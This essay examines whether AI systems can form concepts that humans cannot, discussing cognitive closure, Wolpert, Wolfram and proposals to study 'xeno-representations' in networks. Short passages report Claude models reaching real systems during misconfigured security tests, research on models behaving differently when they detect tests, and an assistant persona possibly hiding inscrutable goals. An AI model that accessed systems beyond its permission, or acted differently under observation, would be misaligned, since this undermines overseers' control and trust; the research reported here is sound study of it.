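# Whether machine cognition can work in ways humans cannot perceive or represent

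## What it would mean for a machine's thinking to be beyond us

Eye specialists cannot tell from a photograph of a retina, the light-sensitive lining at the back of the eye, whether it belongs to a man or a woman. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 26 ophthalmologists who were shown pairs of these photographs and asked to pick the man's were right 51.62% of the time, no better than guessing. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021), a neural network trained on the same kind of photograph was right 86.5% of the time, even though it judged each photograph without a second one to compare.

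Results like these renew the general question of whether artificial intelligence (AI) can detect, represent or infer things that people cannot perceive, conceive or follow. A common argument that it can is that dogs hear sounds that humans cannot, so a machine may think thoughts that humans cannot. The conclusion may be true, but the argument moves directly from hearing to thinking, which changes the meaning of "beyond us" from what people cannot perceive to what they cannot conceive.

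Cognition here means information processing that guides behaviour. A chess program has cognition in this sense, whether or not it is conscious.

### From a photograph to an answer

A neural network is a long calculation. A colour photograph enters it as numbers, three for each dot of the picture (the strengths of red, green and blue). At 224 by 224 dots, the size that Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, used for retinas, that makes a list of 150,528 numbers. The list then passes through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small units, and every unit does the same simple thing: it multiplies the numbers it receives by weights of its own, adds up the results together with a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function. One common function leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. In symbols, a layer that receives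 the list x passes on σ(Wx + b), where W holds the weights, b holds the constants and σ is the non-linear function. (Without σ the whole stack would amount to one layer, because multiplying and adding twice over is still only multiplying and adding.)

As the network processes an input, each layer computes numbers called activations, which become the input to the next layer. The network's final output is a number between 0 and 1, roughly its estimate of the chance that the retina is a man's.

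The weights start at random, or at values left over from an earlier task, and training, rather than an engineer, adjusts them a little at a time to shrink the gap between the network's outputs and the right answers on labelled examples. Berk and colleagues measured this gap for each photograph as −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p), where p is the output and y is the right answer, 0 or 1. If the right answer is 1, an output of 0.9 gives about 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives about 2.30, so confident mistakes count most. The formula has no term for blood vessels or any other part of the eye. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write more generally that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers therefore have to investigate what the activations stand for.

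The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude apply the same principle to text. They turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts the numbers in each list. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from other places in the text, and another part processes each list separately. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next word.

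A feature is a single property of a network's input or activations that the network responds to, such as an edge at a certain angle in a picture or a mention of the colour blue. Barez and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for a structure in the activations that corresponds to a concept people can interpret. This is a reasonable working definition for researchers trying to make sense of a network, but it rules out features beyond human understanding before anyone has looked for them.

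A representation is an internal state that reliably tracks something and that the system uses in its later computation. Suppose one activation in a language model rises whenever the text has the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise, so it tracks the word. If researchers then artificially increase the activation and the model starts to write about blue things, they have shown that the model also uses it. The difference between tracking and use is easy to overlook because one of the most popular research methods does not test for use. Researchers train a small classifier on a network's activations to see whether it can extract some property. If it can, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

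A concept is a distinction that a thinker can apply to new cases and use in reasoning. It doesn't need its own word. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Russian, which requires speakers to choose between *goluboy*, a lighter blue, and *siniy*, a darker one, where English can use "blue" for both. English speakers can still see the difference and quickly learn the rule. So when a network draws a distinction that no language has a name for, the missing name alone is poor evidence that people lack the concept.

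An inference is a step from some representations to a further one. For example, someone working out what day comes four days after Friday counts forward to Tuesday. Pierucci and colleagues cite work by Joshua Engels and others on language models that represent the days of the week as points on a circle and use the circle for this sort of arithmetic, in which the count returns to its start after seven. This way of doing the sum is unfamiliar, but people can understand it because a clock face does much the same for hours.

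### Five ways of being out of reach

| Way of being beyond a person | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Not sensed unaided | Ultraviolet light; ultrasound | Build an instrument that turns the signal into something they can see or hear |
| Not sensed even with instruments | Events in regions of the universe so distant that their light will never arrive here | Reason from theory, without observation |
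| Described but not imagined | The four-dimensional cube; curved space-time | Calculate with the description and check the results |
| Not captured by any concept | Prime numbers, for a dog; no agreed example for people | Perhaps locate the distinction inside a machine and measure its effects |
| Too long to follow | Every multiplication in one run of a large network | Check any single step, divide the work, or look for a shorter account |

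The limits of the unaided senses are real but not very interesting. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) argue in *The end of science?* that whether people can perceive ultraviolet light depends on whether one counts their equipment, since X-ray film, Geiger counters and gravitational-wave detectors all translate signals into a form that human senses can take in. The retinal photographs are a similar case. The specialists could see the whole of each photograph but missed a pattern in it, and their scores rose significantly after about fifteen minutes of teaching on differences that the network had helped to find.

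Machines have no advantage over people with phenomena that no instrument can detect. A machine's only contact with the world is through sensors, or through data that people collected with their own sensors, and a sensor's reading can be sent to a screen as easily as to a network. A network may find something in the reading that a person at the screen misses, but the obstacle for the person is then not sensing.

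The length of a computation is a less serious obstacle to understanding than it may seem. Networks like those Delavari and colleagues trained have tens of millions of weights. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 116 days to use ten million of them once each, and the full computation would take much longer because the network applies the same weight at many places in the image. Yet a schoolchild could do any single step. A task too long for one person may also be manageable for many. Boudry and colleagues observe that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but that the scientific community collectively does. Whether this shared understanding is enough depends on its purpose, since it can let a group vouch for a result that no member could fully explain.

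The serious case is a machine that thinks with a concept humans are unable to have. Many supposed examples are milder, and Pierucci and colleagues identify several that require no such concept. A system may be far better than people at science or programming, but people can still recognise what it is good at. It may acquire goals that nobody intended, but people can still describe them. It may propose hypotheses that no research community was likely to reach, but scientists can understand them once they read them.

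Pierucci and colleagues propose the term xeno-representation for a distinction that a model represents and uses but for which no adequate human concept exists. Researchers might know where in the network it occurs, measure when it is active, and establish how suppressing it changes the model's behaviour, yet still be unable to say what it distinguishes from what. The table has no human example in that row because anyone who could write the distinction out would have the concept. Researchers could at most point to it, by giving its coordinates in the network or an experimental procedure for finding it.

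*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses sets to distinguish concepts that people cannot grasp from those they have not grasped yet. If C_M is the set of concepts a machine uses and C_H is the set people have, then C_M \ C_H contains the machine's concepts that people lack. People may come to understand some of these through effort, a better translation or a good explanation. The paper reserves the term "alien concepts" for those that are effectively untranslatable into human terms. This definition is clear enough but hard to apply. A successful translation shows that a concept is not alien, but a failed one could mean either that the concept is out of reach or that the translators gave up early.

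### The four-dimensional cube

Geometry offers the clearest examples of things people can describe but not imagine. A square has two dimensions, a cube has three, and a tesseract is the same kind of figure in four. Nobody can picture a tesseract the way everybody can picture a cube, but it is easy to find out exactly how one is built.

Give each corner of an ordinary cube three coordinates, each either 0 or 1. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 corners. To get an edge, let one coordinate run from 0 to 1 and hold the other two fixed: there are three choices for the one that runs and four ways to fix the others, hence 12 edges. For a flat face, let two coordinates run and fix the third, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. The same recipe works in any number of dimensions. In a cube of n dimensions, a piece with k dimensions arises when k of the n coordinates run and each of the remaining n − k stays at 0 or 1, so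 the number of such pieces is

2^(n−k) × C(n,k),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. With n = 4 this yields:

- 2⁴ × 1 = 16 vertices (corners)
- 2³ × 4 = 32 edges
- 2² × 6 = 24 square faces
- 2¹ × 4 = 8 cells, each an ordinary cube

Four edges meet at every corner of a tesseract. If each edge is one metre long, the longest diagonal is √4, or 2, metres, compared with roughly 1.73 metres in an ordinary cube. A reader who has followed this far knows several facts about the tesseract for certain but still cannot picture it.

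Boudry and colleagues use the example to separate two abilities. Representational access is the ability to build an accurate description of something, with tools if needed. Imaginative access is the ability to grasp that description intuitively, or to picture what it describes. Physicists can describe the curvature of space-time so well that satellite navigation relies on their equations, but they cannot simply imagine it as they would an apple falling from a tree. Cognitive closure is the condition of a kind of mind that cannot form the concepts needed to grasp some property or theory. Boudry and colleagues complain that philosophers who write about it often argue from a lack of imaginative access as though it were a lack of representational access. The complaint seems fair. We should expect a correct theory of something remote from daily life to bewilder us, so our bewilderment is weak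 evidence about whether we could develop the theory.

Having many dimensions does not by itself make a network's internal workings foreign to human thought. Just before its final step, the network of Delavari and colleagues reduces each retinal photograph to 4,096 activations, which can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. As with the tesseract, people can work with this space mathematically. The formulas for the distance between two points, or for the direction from one to the other, are the same as in three dimensions, and people use them routinely. We cannot tell from the number of dimensions whether the directions in that space correspond to concepts people have or could acquire.

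### Four views

The philosopher Colin McGinn and the linguist Noam Chomsky, among others, hold that the human brain, as a product of evolution, has built-in limits that put some truths outside the concepts it can form, even if a different kind of mind could grasp them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that language models may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. Others counter that nothing a machine can understand is closed to people in principle, because people equipped with writing, computers and one another's help are universal, meaning that they can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. A fourth view is that the problem will shrink on its own, because increasingly capable systems that learn from the same world should converge on similar representations of it, and human concepts are also representations of that world.

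## The view that some thoughts are closed to human minds

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics*, the mathematician Richard Hamming (1980) asks why calculations so often match what later happens in the world. One of his partial explanations is that evolution may have favoured creatures with good models of reality in their minds. He also considers what those minds might leave out, and there he gives the clearest version of the argument from animal senses. Dogs smell odours and hear sounds that people cannot, and there are wavelengths of light that people cannot see. Given the way our brains are wired, he suggests, we should not be surprised that there may be thoughts we cannot think.

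With the unstated parts filled in, the argument runs:

1. Dogs can smell and hear things that humans cannot, and no animal senses everything there is to sense.
2. Evolution shaped these senses for survival and reproduction, and a sense can serve both while missing a great deal.
3. Evolution shaped the human brain in the same way.
4. An organ of thought with this history will have gaps, as the organs of sense do. **(This is the step from sensing to thinking.)**
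5. So there may be thoughts that no human brain can think.

Hamming claims only that there may be thoughts humans cannot think, and he names none. The first three premises are hard to dispute. The step from sensing to thinking is an analogy that needs its own support.

If thoughts were made entirely of what the senses deliver, the limits of a creature's senses would also be the limits of its thought. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls this kind of mind "Humean" after the philosopher David Hume, who held that every idea is a copy of an earlier impression. A Humean mind could never think about atoms, because it has never perceived one. McGinn suggests that dogs and monkeys may have such minds. Humans do not, since people had the concept of an atom long before any instrument could show them one. The argument that some thoughts are closed to humans therefore has to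 rest on the brain being an evolved organ with a particular wiring, and a dog's hearing only illustrates what evolved organs are like.

Hamming himself gives a reason for doubt. He thinks science is too young for natural selection to have fitted the brain to mathematics. Modern science is about 400 years old, or 20 generations at most, and even 4,000 years of science would be only 200 generations. But people do mathematics and physics with brains that evolved for something else. If the brain can do so much that it didn't evolve to do, we can infer rather little about its limits from how it evolved.

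Hamming also retells a story by the physicist Arthur Eddington that could explain why people might never notice a gap in their own thinking. Some men fish in the sea with a net, examine their catch, and conclude that fish in the sea have a minimum size. If human concepts worked like the net, the world would seem to contain only the kinds of things those concepts can represent.

### The dog and the prime numbers

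A stronger version of the argument compares one mind with another, rather than inferring limits on thought from limits on the senses. A dog shown seven biscuits can see and smell every one of them, and may well notice the difference between seven biscuits and two. But as far as anyone knows, it can't grasp that seven is a prime number, a whole number above one that can be divided exactly only by one and itself. A keener nose or an instrument would not help, because the dog's senses already give it all the information it needs.

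McGinn's example is that monkeys cannot grasp the concept of an electron. Rats, monkeys and dogs all seem permanently unable to grasp some truths, including some that are simple by our standards, and it would be odd if humans, who are making the comparison, were exempt. Anyone who thinks humans are exempt needs to give a reason, and the usual one is that people with writing and computers are universal.

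Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, turns the comparison into a piece of statistics. David Wolpert, of the Santa Fe Institute, goes through every other species that has ever lived and asks whether it has the abilities needed to understand physical reality in full. The answer is always no, since each of them fails to understand some part of human science. He then applies Laplace's law of succession, a rule for predicting the next case from a run of earlier ones. If all n cases so far have turned out the same way, and we began with no idea how common that outcome is, the probability that the next case will match them is

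(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten matching cases, this gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next case will match. After a billion, the chance of an exception is roughly one in a billion. Humans are the next case, so they almost certainly have such a deficiency too.

Wolpert rightly calls this argument crude. The rule treats humans as just another species drawn from the same population. Applied to whether a species can write down a mathematical proof, it would have predicted with the same near-certainty that humans can't, because no other species has. We already know that humans are exceptional in this kind of ability. They may still have limits, but counting other species adds very little to the case for them.

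His argument from energy use is better. Brain tissue uses more energy for its weight than almost any other organ, so natural selection should remove mental abilities whose benefits do not justify the energy they use. If a complete account of physics requires an ability that was no use to hunter-gatherers on the African savannah, and that was not a by-product of a useful one, we should expect people to lack it.

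The obvious objection is that people seem to have many abilities that were no use on the savannah, such as particle physics. Wolpert suggests that human minds and tools have improved each other in a loop, but he suspects that this loop has only enlarged the abilities people started with and added none of a new kind. The gap between hunting and particle physics looks huge to us but might be tiny compared with what lies beyond both. This may be true, but it means that no human success could count as evidence against the argument, since any new discovery can be treated as another small extension of the original abilities.

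### Problems, mysteries and closure

Noam Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, at least in principle, from "mysteries", which systematically elude them. According to McGinn, Chomsky suggests that what causes people to behave as they do may be a mystery. A mystery in this sense need not be deep or strange in itself. Prime numbers, for example, would be a mystery to dogs, though human schoolchildren study them.

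Chomsky expects mysteries because of how he thinks minds develop. Fodor (1983), in *The Modularity of Mind*, quotes him comparing the faculties for language and number to bodily organs such as the heart. Children do not learn to grow arms, and Chomsky thinks that much of the mind similarly grows along a course that biology sets. If he is right, the biology that gives humans language and number may also leave out other mental capacities, just as the plan that gives the human body arms rules out wings.

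The philosopher Jerry Fodor uses the term "epistemic boundedness" for the thesis that built-in constraints limit the kinds of problems people can solve, and hence what they can know. It rests on the idea that a mind with no structure could not learn anything, so every mind must begin with some structure, which limits the concepts it can acquire.

Fodor also distinguishes two kinds of built-in structure, which lead to very different limits. One is content, such as the knowledge of possible grammars that Chomsky believes children are born with. The other is machinery, which Fodor illustrates with the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can repeat back only about seven unrelated items after one hearing. Wolpert cites the same limit as a striking sign of how weak human minds are, but people can get round it with pencil and paper. A limit on how much a person can hold in mind at once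 makes some thoughts long and laborious, but it doesn't make them unthinkable.

One objection to Fodor is that people borrow concepts. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still think and talk about elms by relying on botanists who can, and people rely on instruments in the same way. Perhaps the concepts open to a person do not depend only on what is built into their head. Borrowing widens human reach a good deal, but it is less clear how it works when the expert is a machine. Suppose a network reliably sorts cases into two groups and nobody can say what the cases in each group have in common. A person using the network could sort new cases too. But having the concept also involves being able to reason with it, and for that the person would have to keep going back to the network.

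McGinn defines cognitive closure as the inability of a kind of mind to form the concepts that a property or theory requires. The definition concerns kinds of minds, so one person's failure to follow quantum theory does not count. It also concerns the concepts that a mind could ever form, so our present ignorance does not count either. Closure implies nothing about what exists. The invisible parts of the spectrum are as real as the visible parts, and electrons are real even though monkeys cannot form the concept of an electron.

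McGinn adds that a mind closed to an explanation may still be able to tell that one is needed. His Humean mind would notice how solids and liquids behave but would always be puzzled by it, because the explanation involves atoms. He thinks people are in this position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must account for it, just as some natural process must account for how life arose from lifeless matter, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. Introspection shows us our experiences but not how they depend on the brain. He admits that the long failure to solve the problem suggests this but does not prove it. He is more impressed by the depth of the bafflement, a dizzying sense of mystery that people struggle even to put into words.

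### Being baffled and being shut out

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), the philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply that bafflement is the wrong kind of evidence. They first define closure more strictly. The obstacle must lie in the mind, which rules out events too distant for any creature here to observe. It must exist in principle, not just because time or money is short. And it must be complete, so that people cannot produce a true theory of the thing at all.

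Vlerick and Boudry then draw an early form of the distinction between representational and imaginative access. They call a permanent lack of representational access *representational closure* and a permanent lack of imaginative access *psychological closure*. McGinn concludes that people are representationally closed to the link between brain and consciousness. His evidence is that thinking about the link makes people's heads spin and that every candidate explanation feels absurd. Vlerick and Boudry argue that this evidence shows psychological closure at most.

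A theory can make intuitive sense without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, makes good intuitive sense and is false. Quantum mechanics allows a particle to be in two places at once, which may never make intuitive sense to anyone, but physicists can write equations and predict how particles behave. If the theory is broadly correct, they have an accurate account of something they cannot picture. McGinn accepts that people have access to very counterintuitive physics, so he can hardly treat a lack of intuitive grasp as proof that other subjects are closed to human minds.

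McGinn has one argument that goes beyond bafflement. As Vlerick and Boudry describe it, he conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that conscious states are not built out of parts of the brain in that way. This identifies a feature of human thinking that could close a subject to us. But the argument still depends on bafflement, because the main reason to believe its second claim is that nobody can see how consciousness could be understood as parts and laws.

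The reply seems right as far as it goes. It also matters for machines, because a machine might one day produce a correct theory that no person can grasp intuitively. If people could still state the theory and test its predictions, they would be in the position physicists are in with quantum mechanics, and the theory would not be closed to them.

Vlerick and Boudry have shown that one argument for closure fails. They say in a footnote that they have not shown the human mind to be open to everything, or even to the subjects on McGinn's list. They close by declaring that there is no principled reason why science could not remove Chomsky's mysteries, which is more than they have established. By their own standard, proving that a subject is closed to us would require ruling out every possible future science of it, which nobody could do. Nobody can list every truth and show that people could reach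 each one, either, so both sides are arguing about what is plausible.

The comparison with the dog still holds, because it never relied on bafflement. Dogs are not baffled by prime numbers, and they show no sign of noticing that there is anything to be baffled by. Wolpert extends this point to the paramecium, a single-celled organism that can neither answer questions about physical reality nor form the idea of a question. He asks whether understanding reality might require something else, as basic as questions and answers, that people are equally unable to conceive. If so, people would have no feeling of mystery to alert them. Bafflement would then be a poor guide to what is closed to human minds, since people can be baffled by things they can describe correctly and untroubled by things that are closed to them.

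### From human limits to machine reach

The argument also applies to machines. If a mind's limits come from its structure, then a machine with a different structure will have different limits, and it could have thoughts that humans cannot.

The argument so far, if it works, shows that some thoughts are beyond human reach. A machine with a different structure from ours could have some of those thoughts, but the difference in structure does not guarantee it. A pocket calculator, for example, has a very different structure from a brain, and people can easily understand everything it can do.

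A machine might be like a human mind with greater capacity, or it might form concepts in a way that no added capacity would give a human. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, in the London Review of Books, Fodor makes a similar distinction when he sums up McGinn's position by saying that either we're not smart enough to solve the problem of consciousness or we're "smart in the wrong way". He adds that these may come to the same thing, but for machines they probably don't. The dog comparison does not separate the two, since a dog's brain is both smaller than ours and differently organised.

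*What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), by Stephen Wolfram, designer of the Wolfram Language, is mostly about capacity. He starts from what he calls computational irreducibility, which means that for many systems, the only general way to find out what they will do is to run them through every step. Brains cope because even these systems contain regularities that allow shortcuts, and he thinks of concepts as marking those shortcuts. The word "rock", for example, lets a person deal with rocks without tracking the details of each one. Concepts build on other concepts, and a bigger brain or network could hold more shortcuts and follow longer chains of them. By his estimate, human languages have about 30,000 common words, while today's networks can easily contain millions of "emergent concepts", clusters in their patterns of activation, most of which have no word. He leaves open whether these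 are useful in general or only at one point in one network.

Wolfram writes that, faced with a much larger mind, we might resemble a dog listening to people discuss philosophy and catching an occasional "sit" or "fetch". But he expects that the larger mind could give us a rough version of its thoughts that we would understand, which no philosopher can do for a dog. He also reports that most higher abstractions, once he has understood them, do not feel different in structure from the ones he knew before. The same patterns of reasoning apply to new material. If that holds generally, much of what lies beyond our present concepts extends ways of reasoning people already use, and education could bring some of it within reach.

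One of his examples shows how a machine can outdo people without any such concept. People learned to fly helicopters by hand, but quadcopters, which have four rotors, need too many adjustments at once. People could not control them until digital controllers made most of the adjustments. The engineers who design these controllers still understand what the controllers do.

Ben Wheatley makes an informal version of the argument in *Unthinkable thoughts*, a personal blog post from 2024. He starts from the fact that language models represent meaning as lists of numbers. If a list has too few numbers, different things look the same. Google's Street View, for example, sometimes confuses a road on a bridge with the road underneath because both have the same latitude and longitude. An AI with more dimensions available than a human mind might therefore distinguish two concepts that people cannot. Similarly,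 people can pick out a red ball on green grass, but dogs cannot, because they have two kinds of colour sensor instead of three. Wheatley says he has no idea what the human limit is. It might be so high that nobody lives long enough to reach it, or so low that people run into it constantly without noticing.

The bridge example shows how a distinction can disappear without leaving a visible gap, but this distinction is easy to restore. Adding height as a third number, or writing "upper road" beside one of the photographs, is enough to tell the two places apart again. A thought closed to people would have to involve a distinction that no extra number, label or page of notes could restore to them. None of Wheatley's examples involves such a distinction, and it is hard to see how any example could, since readers must be able to tell two things apart to see that someone else is confusing them.

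Wolpert looks for a difference in kind between what humans and other minds can conceive. He points out that all human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols drawn from a finite alphabet. Either reality happens to fit the form of our language, or we notice only the part of it that fits. He remarks that an ant that could describe the world only in terms of pheromone trails might also think itself lucky to have exactly the right equipment. He expects our successors, whether modified organisms or artificial intelligences, to arrive within 50 to 100 years and to be able to conceive of more than we can, so we could then ask them what we are missing.

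This argument is hard to apply to the AI systems people actually build, because digital computers also work on finite strings of symbols from a finite alphabet, and language models learn from human text. If being confined to finite strings limits what humans can think, it limits these machines too. Wolpert does mention machines that could exceed every ordinary computer, but nobody knows how to build one. He also argues that when AI systems begin to make contracts with one another in the form of programs, humans will be unable to compute the outcomes even in theory. Humans indeed cannot compute in general what programs will do, but neither can AI systems that run on ordinary computers, so this limit gives them no advantage over us. Wolpert concedes that his own essay also consists of finite strings of symbols and may therefore be incomplete in the way it describes.

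Fodor's thesis is about human beings, but the reasoning behind it applies to anything that learns. If built-in structure puts some thoughts out of reach, then some thoughts must be closed to a machine too, because it also has a particular arrangement of layers and a particular way of adjusting its weights. Wolfram comes close to the same conclusion when he writes that no finite brain will ever be able to "go all the way". He suspects that combinators, a very abstract notation in which even addition becomes a complicated expression, are in some sense beyond all brain-like systems, a term he applies to both people and artificial networks. A machine might therefore reach thoughts that are closed to people but be unable to reach some that people find easy, so the argument doesn't support ranking dogs, humans and machines on a single scale.

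## The view that networks draw distinctions no human concept matches

Pierucci and colleagues base their case for xeno-representations on how people build and train language models. Training rewards a model for predicting text and, later, for giving answers that people prefer. Since people wrote the text and set the preferences, many of the distinctions that help a model will be ones people already make. But training doesn't require people to share all of them, so a model may come to use some that no human concept matches.

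Pierucci and colleagues express this with sets. M contains all the distinctions that one particular model represents and uses. H contains the members of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request calls for a refusal. The remainder is

X = M \ H,

and its members are the xeno-representations. Human concepts that the model lacks do not appear in this scheme at all.

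The definition doesn't show that X has any members. It also depends heavily on the word "available". In places Pierucci and colleagues mean a concept that humans cannot form, which would be a case of cognitive closure. Elsewhere they hope that researchers will progress from locating a structure to translating part of it and, where possible, understanding it. On that second reading, a distinction belongs to X only until people learn it, and experiments can test only this weaker claim.

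### Weaker senses of "alien"

Most people who call AI alien are making a weaker claim. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), uses the word for AI's strange origin and uneven abilities. He writes that engineers grow such a system more than they design it, and that it may surpass people at enough tasks to be very useful or very dangerous without matching them at every task. This unevenness makes it hard to tell how capable the system is. He adds that researchers can find small mechanisms inside the system but cannot find a description of the whole that they fully understand. This opacity could arise even if every concept in the system were familiar. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer Djorgovski (2025) likewise calls AI effectively alien because its principles, materials and architecture differ from those of biological minds.

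Others use "alien" to describe unintended goals or unlikely hypotheses, neither of which requires a concept that people lack. Pierucci and colleagues cite Marks, Lindsey and Olah on the possibility that an underlying agent with "alien or inscrutable" goals is playing the part of the friendly assistant. Artiles and colleagues discuss coherent research ideas that scientists would be unlikely to produce.

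### What the building and training can show

Several theorems establish that, under suitable conditions, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Pierucci and colleagues observe that these conditions concern properties such as continuity, not whether people can make sense of the function. They correctly infer that a network's architecture does not confine it to human concepts. But a theorem about what some set of weights could compute is little evidence about which weights training actually finds. To learn what a particular trained network computes, we still have to examine it.

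Their discussion of models that learn from one another gives a better reason to expect unfamiliar distinctions. In one of the experiments they cite, Kottur and colleagues trained artificial agents to cooperate by exchanging signals. The agents developed codes that let them perform almost perfectly, but people could make little sense of the codes. Lee, Cho and Kiela started with agents that had already learned to communicate in human language. When further training rewarded success at a non-linguistic task, the agents' messages remained useful to them but drifted away from ordinary language. Ohmer and colleagues found that a code can also change how agents represent what they see, by strengthening the attributes it picks out.

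If models learn more from each other and less from people, they could settle on distinctions that suit them but that people don't make, because a reward for coordination doesn't favour human categories. But a code can be unreadable and still have familiar content, like a shopping list in cipher. These experiments don't show whether the agents' signals conveyed anything for which people have no concept.

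### Locating a distinction without knowing what it means

To find out whether X has any members, researchers would have to study a representation before knowing its meaning. Pierucci and colleagues therefore separate designation, pointing to a structure in the network, from interpretation, saying in human terms what it distinguishes.

Work on smell shows that researchers can map a domain before they have good words for it. The Principal Odor Map, a neural network's arrangement of odorous molecules, preserves relationships between their smells, even though smells are much harder to name in some languages than in others. The map is less helpful as a precedent for concepts people lack, because people can smell the differences themselves.

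A candidate xeno-representation has to meet three conditions:

1. **Reproducible.** Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined set of contexts.
2. **Causally active.** Changing the structure changes the model's later computation or its behaviour.
3. **Resistant to description.** The available methods of interpretation give a weak or unstable account of what the structure distinguishes, even though the structure itself is stable.

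To test for causal activity, researchers alter the activations that make up the structure and compare the results with those of the unaltered model on the same input. In symbols, they look for

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z)),

where Z is the candidate, δ is the change, Y is some measured effect, and "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They also need to make changes of the same size in random directions, since almost any large disturbance will affect a model's output. And they should confirm the effect on fresh data, because a search through thousands of structures will turn up some striking effects by chance.

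Resistance to description is the only condition that separates a xeno-representation from a familiar one, and it is the hardest to interpret. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, so a badly chosen direction in the activations might respond to legal Latin, recipes and the colour green. That direction would be reproducible and would affect the output, and no single label would fit it, but every part of it would be familiar. Pierucci and colleagues list further signs that would strengthen the case for a candidate, such as independent methods recovering a related structure. Showing that the candidate does not split into simpler parts that people can describe would also help.

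The paper sets out a research programme and reports no confirmed case of a xeno-representation. It describes its examples as hypothetical. One is the "echoid", which makes distant parts of a text more likely to share some feature of spelling. The paper acknowledges that people could describe an echoid completely, which by the paper's own definition puts it in H and not in X. At the other extreme are "xenofolds", structures spread over many layers that researchers could identify only by the relations among their parts and by their effects.

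Pierucci and colleagues discuss a real incident to show how hard it is to identify the internal states behind an action. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had reached real computer systems during misconfigured security tests. In its chain of thought, the working a model produces before it answers, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it was not. Anthropic later cautioned against inferring what the model believed from that text alone. Pierucci and colleagues warn readers not to take the incident as evidence of a xeno-representation.

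A better example of a mismatch with human concepts comes from research on whether models know they are being tested. The experiments that Pierucci and colleagues cite suggest that detecting a test, mentioning it and behaving differently because of it can vary partly independently. The everyday concept therefore fits the model badly, since people might expect knowing about a test to be a single state. But researchers were able to replace it with several more exact concepts, all of which people understand.

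### Halfway between love and a theorem

Pierucci and colleagues ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states, roughly, that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Between love and hate, people can name affection, ambivalence and dislike. Between love and the theorem they have nothing to name. In a language model, however, each may correspond to a list of activations. If the lists are z_A and z_B, then

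z(α) = (1 − α)z_A + αz_B

gives a point for every α from 0 to 1. At α = 0 the point is love, at α = 1 it is the theorem, and at α = 1/2 it is exactly halfway.

The paper acknowledges that the existence of a point halfway between love and the theorem is not interesting in itself. There is also a well-defined point halfway between London and New York, but it is only a spot in the Atlantic. The point matters only if the model uses the region between the two concepts. In the paper's thought experiment, researchers gradually steer a model from love towards the theorem. At one stage, it might describe personal relationships in terms of consistency and limitation. At another, self-reference might become more frequent. Later, the model might associate proof, affection and contradiction in a regular way that no human concept captures. If these changes were smooth and repeatable, the researchers would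 know the effects of the intermediate states but not their meaning.

Even if the experiment worked, steering might put the model into states that no ordinary text produces. The results would then show how the model reacts to interference, not that it uses the midpoint to represent something. To show that, researchers would need to find ordinary inputs that bring the model to the same region. Most of the effects in the story are also ones that people can follow. For example, a poet could write about a love that cannot vouch for itself. Only the final regularity is supposed to be beyond human concepts, and nobody has observed it.

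Another hypothetical example from Pierucci and colleagues is more plausible. In it, a feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that seems about to resolve but does not, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent main object turns out to be background. People would say that each case involves an expectation that has to be revised. They suggest that the model might group the cases by something more precise. It might, but a person with five examples and a rough description has already begun to learn the concept, since people learn many concepts from examples.

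### Why the features found so far look familiar

Researchers keep finding familiar things in networks, such as sentiment, places and refusal, which is puzzling if networks can represent so much. Pierucci and colleagues call this a "Fermi paradox", after the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy that seems to have room for them. They answer that researchers mostly find what their methods are designed to find. To train a classifier on a network's activations, researchers need examples labelled with a property they already have in mind. Network Dissection, a method for image networks, compares units with a fixed list of visual concepts. Researchers looking for the "persona vectors" behind a model's character traits begin by describing a trait in ordinary language. Some tools need no labels, such as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many features, but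 researchers still commonly judge the results by whether people can label them.

This is a good reason not to treat published features as a fair sample, though the history of the field weakens it a little. Barez and colleagues describe early researchers who inspected individual units by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, line length, brackets and negation, even though nobody had trained the networks to have such units. The researchers may still have passed over units that made no sense to them, so their work shows that networks develop familiar features on their own, but not how common those features are.

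The bias could also affect features that researchers think they understand. Djorgovski recalls that after Giovanni Schiaparelli reported a network of lines on Mars in 1877, many other astronomers thought they saw them too, and Percival Lowell drew detailed maps of what he mistook for irrigation canals. Someone who labels a feature "expectation violation" after looking at a few dozen examples might similarly replace the model's actual distinction with the nearest human one.

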